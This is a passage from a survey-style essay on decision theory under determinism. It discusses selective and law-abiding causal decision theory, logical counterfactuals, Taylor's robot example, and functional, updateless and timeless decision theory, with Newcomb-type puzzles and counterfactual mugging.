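In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) agree that Suzie should take Bet 2, but they don't think she has to give up causal reasoning. They describe Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. If she bets, she wins a car if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that H is true, but she also knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet.

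"If I bet, I would win a car" is very probably true on Lewis's account, and it still gives Simone no reason to bet, because she could win only by breaking a law of nature. So a counterfactual can be true and yet irrelevant to a decision. Sandgren and Williamson build this into a theory they call Selective Causal Decision Theory, which has three steps:

1. Strike out each combination of an act and a state that the agent knows would violate the laws of nature.
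2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the states that remain so that they sum to 1.
3. Calculate causal expected utility with the new probabilities, and choose the act that scores highest.

In Suzie's case, P rules out Bet 1 and the falsity of P rules out Bet 2. Bet 1 can therefore only lose her $1 and Bet 2 can only gain her $1, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, no outcome is ruled out, so the theory still recommends two-boxing.

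Other causal decision theorists reply to Ahmed that Suzie doesn't face a decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson answer that his argument would apply to every choice in a deterministic world, and that compatibilists reject it anyway. James Joyce gives a more careful version. He thinks the umbrella case is a real decision because the agent can describe the states without mentioning what determines her choice. Suzie can't do this because her winnings depend on what determines her choice, so he thinks she is only finding out what she will do.

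Sandgren and Williamson test Joyce's reply with a bet in which three possible states each determine what the agent does.

| | State P (determines act 2) | State Q (determines act 1) | State R (determines act 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Act 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ian is practically certain of R, and Barbara is practically certain of Q. If this is not a decision, there is no advice to give either of them. Yet it seems clear that Ian should choose act 1 and Barbara act 2. The selective theory agrees, because only the 100 is left for act 2, while act 1 scores close to 200 for Ian and close to −100 for Barbara. (Barbara's case is stranger than it looks. Being practically certain of Q, she must also be practically certain that she will choose act 1, the act she should avoid.)

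Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory is evidential decision theory (EDT) under another name, although EDT gives the same two figures for Suzie's bets. They exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because the act would be bad news. The two theories differ when the predictor is fallible. Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) also makes the agent's beliefs about determination decisive, since it holds that whether she should follow EDT or CDT depends on whether she thinks that facts she can't affect determine her act.

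The selective theory is least convincing when an agent is just short of certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that the past determines which bet she takes. If she may rule out an outcome only when she is certain that it breaks the laws, she has to go back to Bet 1, although she will almost certainly lose a dollar. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a lower threshold and a rule based on what she knows, and don't choose among the three. They defend the strict rule by saying that a small loss of confidence can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it justifies taking Bet 1.

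An ordinary determinist doesn't rule out any of her options, because she doesn't know which of them would violate the laws of nature. The $5-or-$10 program is in a similar position until it finishes its comparison, but it still has to assign a payoff to the bill it won't take.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

The small miracle causes a different problem when an agent bets on the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) discuss another of Ahmed's cases in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. A scientist has strong evidence for a system of deterministic laws, L, and must either endorse or deny L in her paper. She wants only to be right.

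Suppose L is true and she endorses it. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose she in fact denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. In the world where she endorses it, L is true and the past is the same as ours, so that past and L together determine that she endorses it. In our world she has the same past but denies L, so L is false and her denial is correct. Denying would therefore succeed whenever endorsing would. She can't be less confident that denying would succeed than that endorsing would, so CDT permits her to deny L however strong her evidence for it.

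In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces these problems to a single source. Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence. She can't influence the past or the laws of nature, but together they imply her choice. Daniel Nolan describes the options as a trilemma: change the past, change the laws, or admit that doing otherwise is impossible.

Williamson and Sandgren's main proposal is to consider impossible worlds in which our past and our laws both hold and the scientist still does what they rule out. To keep one contradiction from bringing in all the others, they count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains, other things being equal. In an example they borrow from Nolan, a world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than a world in which every statement is true. With this ranking,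 L would still have been true if the scientist had denied it, so she does best to endorse L if she thinks it more likely true than false.

They also suggest rewording the bet to concern the laws of the actual world, which avoids impossible worlds but doesn't work for every version of the case. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. The dispute remains unsettled. Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a very broad class can recommend both betting sensibly on deterministic laws and taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Fusco defends CDT against him by treating the laws as a kind of predictor.

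### The robot that did X

The logical version of the problem is clearest in an example by Jessica Taylor, who has written online about the foundations of decision theory. A robot studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and reads its own source code, A. It believes it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A returns X.

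The robot still remembers thinking that it could do Y, and it wants to agree with its earlier self. If it could have done Y, there should be a possible world in which it did. But in that world A returns Y, which contradicts the mathematical fact that A returns X.

One way to imagine the robot choosing otherwise is to suppose a small miracle. After the robot reads "A", a stray event alters a circuit and makes it do Y. The altered robot no longer runs A, so no mathematical fact has to change. Schwarz has said something similar about Newcomb's problem, in a passage quoted by a 2026 essay on the Bentham's Bulldog blog, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing, and that nothing about this is impossible.

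This answer is coherent, but it describes a robot that suffered a fault. A twin robot running A in another building would still do X, and anyone who predicted X from reading A would still have predicted it. The robot may instead want to know what would have followed if its reasoning had led to Y, and there are three main answers to that question.

### Keeping the code and changing its output

The most direct answer is to keep the code and suppose that A returns Y. Claims about what would follow are called logical counterfactuals, and functional decision theory relies on them. They are attractive because if A returned Y, it would do so everywhere it ran, so the twin would do Y as well.

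Taylor objects that reasoning about such a world can't go very far. The robot can prove that A returns X by running A, and everything follows from the resulting contradiction. Most defenders of logical counterfactuals respond by limiting which facts the robot may use, much as Williamson and Sandgren limit the impossibilities in their worlds. These defenders then have to say which facts to leave out.

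Soares and Fallenstein show how hard it is to specify what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. If another program copies the agent's action 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing, changing the agent's output clearly affects that program. The effect is much less clear for a program whose behaviour correlates with the agent's without referring to the agent, or for one that relies on a rough model of the agent. They ask which laws of logic the changed output would violate, and they aren't sure that the question is meaningful.

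The Bentham's Bulldog essay generalizes this objection. It finds no basis for saying whether your brother's algorithm would return a different output if yours did. It argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably runs an algorithm similar, but not identical, to the agent's. If there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would return in a logically impossible world, logical counterfactuals can't guide the agent's choice even in Newcomb's problem.

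An obvious repair is to have the agent ask what it would expect to find if it learned that its algorithm two-boxes, instead of supposing something impossible. The essay's counterexample is a predictor who looks only at a gene. People with the gene tend to two-box, but their choices don't affect whether they have it. An agent that learned that its algorithm two-boxes would think it more likely that it had the gene and that the box was empty. The repaired method recommends one-boxing even though the predictor never examined the agent's algorithm, because it follows any correlation and not just the logical connections it was supposed to follow.

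The charge is too strong for exact copies. Suppose the twin runs a translation of A into another programming language, and the robot can prove that the translation never changes what a program returns. Then "A returns Y" implies that the twin does Y. The robot can see this without consulting a ranking of impossible worlds or finding out what A actually returns. There is no such proof for a brother or a predictor with a rough model, and the charge seems right in those cases. Some similarity between algorithms other than correlation might cover these cases, but nobody has yet described one that works in general.

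The proof about the twin is also ordinary logic. A robot that hasn't yet run A can use it without supposing anything it knows to be false. This suggests the robot might not need logical counterfactuals.

### Conditionals that are useful only before the choice

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y; there are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. But before the robot acts, it doesn't know which action it will take, and it can use material conditionals, the "if" statements of standard logic that the proof-searching agent relied on. Once the robot has done X and knows it, every material conditional that begins "if I do Y" is true simply because it didn't do Y.

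Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that people need nothing stronger to make a decision. His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The left tap has no label and the right one is marked "c", which Bob takes to mean "cold". So there are two situations that he considers possible:

- He turns on the left tap and gets hot water.
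- He turns on the right tap and gets cold water.

"If I turn on the left tap, I will get hot water" holds in both, because in the second he doesn't turn on the left tap. The sentence is useful because Bob also considers it possible that he will turn on the left tap. Bonanno therefore assumes that a deliberating agent thinks she might take any of the available actions. Given that assumption, it does no harm that such sentences are also true in cases where she doesn't take the action.

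After Bob decides on the left tap, only the first situation remains, and any claim that begins "if I turn on the right tap" becomes true. Yet he can still sensibly say that if he turned on the right tap, the water would be cold. Bonanno reads this as a restatement of what Bob believed before he chose. He reads "if I had turned on the right tap" the same way, as long as nothing has surprised Bob since. The robot could likewise say that Y would have been worse, restating what it believed before it acted.

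Bonanno also gives an example in which a material conditional would be a bad guide. Pete and Gus each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep $1,000, or play, which doubles his money if his card is higher and loses it all if his card is lower. Pete holds the 1 and Gus holds the 2. Zack has seen only Gus's card, and he is sure that Pete wouldn't play a card he knew was lower. Zack writes, "If Pete plays, he will win." Jack has seen both cards and writes, "If Pete plays, he will lose." If Pete quits, both material conditionals are true. But if Pete had trusted Zack's note and played, he would have lost his $1,000.

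Zack's conditional is true only because Pete won't play a losing card, just as the conditional in the misleading proof about the $10 is true only because the agent won't take it. Bonanno keeps such conditionals out of an agent's own deliberation with a second assumption, which he calls independence. If the agent thinks she might take one action in a given environment, she must also think she might take any other action there. In the version with probabilities, the probability of each environment must be the same whichever action she takes.

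Bonanno understands independence as excluding the belief that the environment settles one's choice in advance, but the robot believes that its code settles its choice. It can still meet his formal condition as long as it hasn't worked out what A returns. But the condition also rules out the thought "if I do Y, my twin will do Y" and any connection between the agent's choice and the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. The robot can drop independence in order to reason about its twin, but then it needs another way to avoid conditionals like Zack's. Demski, who discussed the robot with Taylor, thinks a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead, and treat them as basic rather than as ratios. He believes this would avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

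Taylor used to hold the nonrealist view. She mainly objects that it makes judgements about a choice depend on who is judging. A faster computer that has already run A knows that the robot won't do Y, so all its conditionals about Y are empty, and it can't use them to judge whether the robot chose well. Restating an earlier belief doesn't help, because the computer never regarded Y as open.

The shower example raises a related problem. Bob is in Italy, where "c" stands for *caldo* ("hot"). By Bonanno's rule, his claim that the right tap would have given cold water counts as true, since he believed it before choosing. Bonanno accepts this and calls such claims subjective. But Bob was wrong about what the right tap would do, and he would want to know that before his next shower. Bonanno can attribute the mistake to Bob's beliefs about the plumbing, because his model includes a function that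 gives the outcome of each action in each environment. However, that function also gives outcomes for actions that nobody takes, so it seems to contain the information that the nonrealist hoped to do without.

### Different choice, different code

Taylor herself proposes that the robot has asked the wrong question, because one piece of source code can't produce two different policies. If the robot had done Y after reading "A", its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too. It would then have read something else, perhaps "B". On this view, which she calls policy-dependent source code, the robot no longer has to imagine that A returns Y.

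What the robot would have done instead depends on the rest of its policy. Suppose code B could produce either of two policies that both include "do Y on reading 'A'".

- If the policy also includes "do Y on reading 'B'", the robot reads "B" and does Y.
- If the policy includes "do X on reading 'B'", the robot reads "B" and does X, and it never reaches the situation in which it would have done Y.

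So the robot has to compare whole policies. Taylor intends it to ignore its observations, including the text "A", while comparing them, but it may use anything it has proved. This requires giving up the natural assumption that an agent's observations so far depend only on its earlier actions. The robot can then safely prove that A returns X. The proof no longer makes conditionals about Y vacuously true, because a robot that did Y wouldn't be running A. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

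Demski asks whether this only moves the contradiction further back. If programmers wrote A, then a robot with code B doesn't fit the history of how its code was written. Taylor replies that the history would have been different too. The programmers would have written B, for some reason that eventually traces back to different initial conditions, laws or random events. In terms of Nolan's trilemma, she accepts that the past would have been different. Ahmed recommends much the same attitude to his bet, in which Suzie chooses between a world where P was true all along and one where it was false all along.

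Taylor accepts that her proposal doesn't specify which code the robot would have had, since many programs produce any given policy. Sometimes this makes no difference, but it can change what the twin does. The twin would also have run B if the programmers had written B for the whole production line, but it would still have run A if someone had tampered with this robot alone. Taylor doesn't claim to have a finished theory, but she thinks her proposal has better prospects than logical counterfactuals because it doesn't begin with a contradiction.

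Demski's strongest objection concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path and a right path. Going left has always given a reward of 10, and the agent's actual code goes left. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable world containing such code might be very different from the agent's own, and the reward for going right might be 100 there. The agent would then go right for a reward that its own world doesn't offer.

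Demski develops this with a series of imaginary programs. Program N goes left unless at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose that the worlds in which people write such odd programs vary, and that one in ten is much better than anything available in the agent's own world. By about N = 10, one of the programs probably lives in one of these better worlds. That program would go right whenever the agent has gone left on more than 90% of its turns. The agent would like to be that program, and going left would prove that it isn't, so it goes right. It can therefore never settle into going left, although left is plainly better. He admits that he is guessing at how such an agent would reason.

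Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals describe an even stranger situation. Suppose the agent's code maximises some quantity U, and going left obviously gives more U. If the agent goes right, there are three possible explanations: going right maximises U after all, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. If we keep the code fixed, we have to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to believe. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to learn that its code isn't that of a pure maximiser. She distinguishes what the agent thinks it is maximising from what its behaviour actually maximises, and only the second depends on its policy. She concedes that her view has a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an agent's choice as evidence about what kind of agent it is. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this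 exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

Taylor's answer explains well why an agent that goes right probably has different code. It doesn't explain why the payoffs in the world where that code is likely to exist should count in the present choice, which was Demski's complaint. The agent could avoid the lucky worlds by changing as little as possible, supposing that its code is A′, which is identical to A except that it goes right this time, and keeping the payoffs it has observed. Taylor regards this as one version of her proposal. But nobody wrote A′, so the agent must either imagine programmers who had some reason to add the exception, which brings back the question of what else is different in their world, or treat the exception as a small miracle, in which case its twin still runs A and goes left.

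## Choosing the output of the function one computes

An agent can ask what its existing code should return, instead of imagining that it has different code. Three related theories turn this idea into a decision rule. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT.

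An agent that follows any of these theories regards itself as one instance of an algorithm and works out what that algorithm should return on the current input, rather than looking for a better algorithm. The output it chooses will also be the result everywhere else the same function runs, such as in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's accurate model of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types and tokens to explain how FDT differs from CDT. If the word "box" appears ten times on a page, the page contains ten tokens of one type. A CDT agent considers changing a single token, her own physical act, while an FDT agent considers changing the type, which would change all its tokens.

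### The rule

Yudkowsky has written the rule in roughly this form:

choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) × P("this computation returns a" ↪ o | the rest of the universe)

- The letter a stands for each available action in turn.
- U(o) is the value of outcome o, summed over outcomes as in the general formula for expected utility.
- P is the probability that o would come about, supposing that the computation returned a. "The rest of the universe" is whatever else the agent takes as given about the world.
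- "This computation" refers to the formula itself. It doesn't refer to the agent's whole brain or body.

The last part is not circular, because the agent can calculate the formula's result using only a name for that result. Someone solving a crossword can similarly reason about 17 across before she has the answer, for instance by noting that its third letter is also the first letter of 4 down. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent's model of the world a variable for the output of its decision function, and the agent can use this variable without knowing its value.

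The agent also needs a way to work out what would follow from each output. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. The method changes one variable, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves that variable's own causes as they were. *Decision theory* illustrates this with a beach, where the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out what would have happened if last Wednesday had been sunny, we set the weather to "sunny", keep the day as Wednesday and recalculate the size of the crowd, without inferring that it must have been summer.

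In symbols, the two theories differ in what they set:

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(act = a)]
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(output of my decision function = a)]

As before, V is how well things go; "do" marks the item that the agent sets. FDT needs a diagram showing what depends on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has one. Pearl explained how to learn a causal diagram from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. (It is the problem of logical counterfactuals in another form.)

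### Newcomb's problem under the rule

For the program that chooses between $5 and $10, both rules give the same answer, because only the program's own act depends on what its function returns. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also depends on what the function returns.

When a CDT agent sets her act, she does not change the prediction, so the chance q that box B is full is the same for both acts. An FDT agent's diagram shows the act and the prediction as effects of her function's output, so setting the output changes both.

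| | Chance that box B is full if she one-boxes | Chance that box B is full if she two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | q | q | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The theories disagree only about whether the prediction varies with the act. FDT doesn't require any signal to travel back in time. Its defenders think it is a mistake to imagine the act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who has faced a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. She thinks that if she had taken one box, she would have left with nothing, but in that imagined case the perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

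The FDT agent doesn't change her mind at the last moment, even though she is nearly certain that she will one-box and is therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. To evaluate two-boxing, she supposes that her function returns "two-box", and under that supposition box B is probably empty. She doesn't just add the other box's $1,000 to what she currently expects to find in box B. Because she sets the output instead of conditioning on it, she can do this however confident she is of one-boxing, and the 0/0 problem doesn't arise.

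FDT's figures are the same as EDT's here, but the theories disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself protects the throat. Of people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. EDT seems to advise against chewing, because chewing is evidence of having the gene, though some of its defenders reply that an agent who notices her craving already has that evidence. FDT advises chewing, because the gene doesn't depend on what the agent's function returns, and chewing improves her chance of survival whether or not she has the gene.

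The same reasoning can lead FDT to recommend taking both boxes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill imagines a predictor who predicts from nationality alone, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the prediction was made. Several people who replied to him accept two-boxing here, since an English agent who takes one box will still find it empty. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes FDT's advice depend on facts about the predictor's method that most statements of Newcomb's problem leave out.

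Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That explanation is harder to apply to a problem that Soares and Levinstein adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In it, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He chose yesterday which city to visit, using a perfect prediction of where you will be. You value your life at $1,000, and you can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

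A CDT agent who is 90% confident of staying is 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. She values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But as she becomes surer that she will flee, the value she assigns to staying rises. On James Joyce's account, her confidence in staying settles at 50.05%, where the two options have equal value. An FDT agent expects to meet Death whichever city she picks, so she stays and saves the dollar that fleeing would cost.

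Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the CDT agent a coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so it would give her a 50% chance of survival. She declines because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, and so calculates that she already has at least a 50% chance. This seems a clearer failure than leaving Newcomb's game with $1,000, since she knows that she will die without the coin.

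Yudkowsky also claims that his way of imagining alternatives has the advantage of being testable. A TDT agent who usually takes one box can take both "just once for curiosity", and she will get what she predicted. A CDT agent who tries one-boxing has to revise her prediction for that round. Yudkowsky gives the causal theorist a test too, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button and the box turns out to be empty. Each side's experiment supports its own theory. He accepts that no observation can settle the dispute, because it concerns the results of decisions that nobody makes. Still, the curious agent's experiment is closer to what a deliberator wants to know, since a deliberator will act on her own reasoning and not under an outside force.

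### From acts to policies

So far the function has had a single input. Usually an agent observes something before acting, and its function has a separate output for each observation. What a predictor does may depend on the output for an observation that the agent never makes.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* is the standard example. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks you for $100. Nothing further will happen whether you pay or not. But Omega tells you that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided you are someone who would pay on tails.

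An agent who starts from what she now knows will refuse. The coin has landed tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both give this answer, and TDT's answer seems to be undefined. Before the toss, the sum comes out differently:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

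Under UDT, the agent chooses a policy by this second method and then carries it out. The agent compares complete plans, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and finds the best one. It then looks up what that plan prescribes for the observation it has made, and so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent likewise compares policies, although they present the simpler version, in which it compares acts.

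MacAskill raises the worry that an "updateless" agent ignores evidence, as the name suggests. Suppose you originally expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then you tasted both and preferred hummus. If you go by your original beliefs, it seems you should order avocado. Demski answers that the policy with the highest value by your original beliefs is "order whichever I turn out to like", which means ordering hummus. Evidence still determines what the agent does, but it doesn't change the probabilities the agent uses to compare policies.

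In most decisions this makes no difference. It does in counterfactual mugging, where the agent gives a weight of one half to an outcome that she knows didn't happen. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5s in the sum come from when Omega has already reported the result. The 0.5s describe the agent's situation before the toss, and someone who declines to pay can say that she is no longer in it. A short entry on LessWrong, the forum where this debate began, notes that people's intuitions depend on how the problem is presented. Most people will pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. But the slogan that rational agents should win could be a reason to keep the $100.

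A symmetrical version, which someone suggested in an online discussion, is better for the payer. Omega now asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
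| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two versions of the agent, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, only one of whom ever exists. If the coin lands heads and the agent treats what she would have done on tails as settled, refusing to pay saves her $100. The same is true if it lands tails. An agent who reasons this way after each toss never pays and gets nothing, while one who follows the best policy always gets $9,900.

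The table strongly supports choosing policies when every version of the agent benefits, but it doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where the agent who has to pay is never the one who collects. In the same discussion, a sceptic argued that an agent could consistently care only about the situations it might still be in, and it is hard to find a mistake in such an agent's reasoning about Nesov's case.

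### What is up for choice

FDT relies on the puzzle's premise that a fixed algorithm's output is a mathematical fact. The agent's choice can determine what its copies do only because the function must return the same output wherever it is computed. The agent can one-box or cooperate with its twin by completing the computation it is already running, without adopting a new algorithm.

However, the agent chooses only the output of its function, not the function itself. This is still true when it chooses a policy. The policy is just a longer output, even though it resembles an algorithm in giving an action for every observation. The rule the agent uses to compare policies is in place before the comparison and remains the same afterward.

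Suppose a program's rule is to return whatever gives the lowest payoff. It can evaluate which output of its own function would be best, but "best" will mean "lowest", so it will return 5. It can't discover in this way that it ought to be maximising. So the theory explains well how an agent with a fixed algorithm can decide what to do, but it must assume that the agent already has the right algorithm to follow.

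### Which program a physical object runs

The economist Robin Hanson objected to TDT, arguing that a physical object doesn't have a unique program. We can describe any object as a program plus data, and we can divide the two in many ways. At one extreme, the laws of physics are the program and the arrangement of particles is the data. Everything then runs the same program, so an agent told to choose for all instances of its program might act as though it controlled every object in the universe. At the other extreme, each physical state is a separate program, and the agent controls nothing outside itself. Hanson concluded that we can't get definite advice from the theory until someone specifies how to divide program from data.

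Yudkowsky replied that "this computation" picks out a single mathematical object, the formula, so the agent doesn't need to find a class of objects that share its program. The agent asks what else would be true if the formula had a certain value. He compared this to typing 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator. When it shows 6, we can take this as a fact about addition, as a fact about how certain circuits behave, or as a sign that 3 + 3 is even. These descriptions may suggest different conclusions about a second calculator, but the conclusions won't conflict if our reasoning is sound. The agent also wouldn't seem to control the laws of physics, because if it could see that an option was incompatible with them, it would already know that the option wasn't its output.

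Dai agreed that Hanson had found a real problem, but suggested that an agent could start with a division into program and data, as it starts with its goals and prior beliefs. People who build an agent already divide it this way. CDT also relies on a choice about where the agent ends. Its formula allows someone to treat the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma as one agent with four options. But starting points can hide unsolved problems. As one participant in the exchange remarked, a theorist content to say "optimise given your prior about the opponent" would never have discovered game theory's notion of equilibrium.

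Yudkowsky's reply is the better of the two because it replaces the question "is that object running my program?" with "what follows if my formula has this value?". Hanson's extreme cases are then no longer a problem, since nothing follows about how a rock behaves. Programs that are similar but not identical remain a hard case, which requires a general theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical facts. Yudkowsky said that an onlooker who knew one program's output and wanted to infer the other's would need this theory just as much, so its absence isn't a defect specific to TDT. He is right about that, but the onlooker, unlike the agent, doesn't have to risk anything on the answer.

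### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

MacAskill goes further than Hanson and denies that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the foreigners also use the sign to mark negative numbers, their calculator works out the answer and then flips its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill infers that an agent could interpret the predictor's simulation as running her algorithm or a different one, and that under FDT she should one-box on the first interpretation and two-box on the second.

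A reply posted below the essay accepts that the machines may not be "the same" but says they only need to be isomorphic, meaning that the states of one correspond step by step to those of the other. If your simulation outputs "deux boîtes" when you output "two-box", you can compare that pair of outputs with "one-box" and "une boîte". You and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't affect how much money you get.

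This reply works for the calculators, because when ours shows 7336, the foreign one shows −7336, whatever the minus sign means. The money in box B depends in the same way on a physical result inside the predictor's machine, and relabelling that result doesn't change whether the money is there. FDT needs a dependence between two outputs, and a change of notation doesn't remove it.

The reply doesn't address MacAskill's second objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a complicated process runs a huge number of algorithms at once, because there are so many ways to match its states to the steps of a computation. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes, which is absurd. Demski grants that a satisfactory account of computation must avoid this result, and doesn't claim to have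 one. He argues that others need such an account too, including anyone who thinks that whether a creature is suffering depends on what its brain computes. It might help to count only matches that someone could write down without first working out what the agent will decide. A chance match with the economy would probably fail this test, and the predictor's simulation of the agent would pass it.

Some people doubt that the theory needs an abstract computation at all. One commenter on *Decision theory* compares the abstract computation to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. On this view, we could relate the process in the agent's head directly to the process in the predictor's, just as we can say that two plants are alike without supposing that both are copies of an ideal plant. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as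 separate things. They say they mention a shared function only to make the theory easier to explain.

### Supposing an output without concluding that it is best

Yudkowsky himself noticed another difficulty after reading work by Gary Drescher. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, mutual cooperation scores 2 and mutual defection scores 1. The program has worked out that cooperating is worth 2, and it knows that it always returns the option with the highest value. If it then supposes that it returns "defect", it could infer that defecting must be worth more than 2.

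The inference would be sound if the program had watched an exact copy of itself defect, because it would then have learned something about what the options are worth. But when the program only supposes an output to evaluate it, the inference makes whichever option it supposes look better than the others. The program can't avoid this by refusing to draw any conclusions from the supposition, because when it supposes that it defects, it needs to conclude that its copy would defect too.

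Yudkowsky suggested two ways to allow one conclusion and block the other. The first separates physical deductions from logical ones. Under the supposition, the program may infer what other machines do, but not that its own comparison came out differently. The second orders logical facts like causes and effects. "Defecting is worth more than cooperating" comes before "my output is 'defect'", which comes before the copy's act. The program can then suppose a different output without changing the facts that come before it, just as setting the weather at the beach to "sunny" in Pearl's method doesn't change the season.

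The second proposal works if the diagram has one item for the function's output, with both players' acts below it. But the copy makes its own comparison, so the diagram could instead give each player a separate output and trace both back to the shared fact about which option is worth more. Setting one player's output would then leave the other's unchanged, and the program would reason as CDT does. The result depends on where in the diagram the two programs join, and Yudkowsky's suggestion doesn't include a rule for deciding that. The difficulty resembles the five-and-ten problem, where an agent also draws a false conclusion about payoffs from what its own output would show. It also leads to Taylor's complaint that a maximiser with fixed code has to regard any act it considers as the one that maximises.

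### Whether an agent is its algorithm

All three theories encourage the agent to identify with something more abstract than a particular body. An example from an online discussion gives one reason to do so. Five rooms are numbered on the outside from 1 to 5, and in each occupied room a copy of you writes a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number differs from the number written by at most 1. If you write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If you decide on 7, every room is empty. A copy in a particular room can't very well ask what it should do given that it exists, because the decision determines which copies exist. It seems more natural to say that the algorithm decides and the copies carry out the decision.

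Others in these exchanges think the agent shouldn't identify with its algorithm either. Suppose your algorithm allows only a short time for thought and then acts on whatever it has. Any reasoning you do after that no longer affects what your body does. An algorithm with a later deadline would serve you better, but it is a different algorithm and may not be running anywhere. On this view, if the algorithm in your head disagrees with the one you would want to follow, "so much the worse" for the one in your head, but you should still either keep your thinking short enough for the existing algorithm to use or build a better one.

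Someone replied that the parts of you that find fault with the algorithm and would build a replacement are also processes in your head. If we count them as part of the algorithm, then you are the algorithm after all. The answer was that an algorithm is a definite, finite text, and agents seldom know themselves in that form. An agent's goals might not even be in its initial code. It might have to learn them from the world, in which case it couldn't work out what it wants just by studying the code.

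This is a fair description of people, who often discover what they want by living, but it is less convincing as a way out of the puzzle. When the $5-or-$10 program has a deadline and "would prefer" a later one, the program either computes that preference or doesn't. If it does, the preference is an output of the fixed algorithm, and so is any attempt to build a replacement. If it doesn't, the better algorithm is a standard other people can use to judge the program, but it can't guide the program's choice.

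## Adopting a different decision procedure

A program that can rewrite its own code can evaluate a rewrite the same way it evaluates taking a bill, by working out what would follow. People do something similar when they sign a contract with a penalty for backing out, or when they build a machine to make later decisions for them. Causal decision theory often recommends adopting a different procedure in this way.

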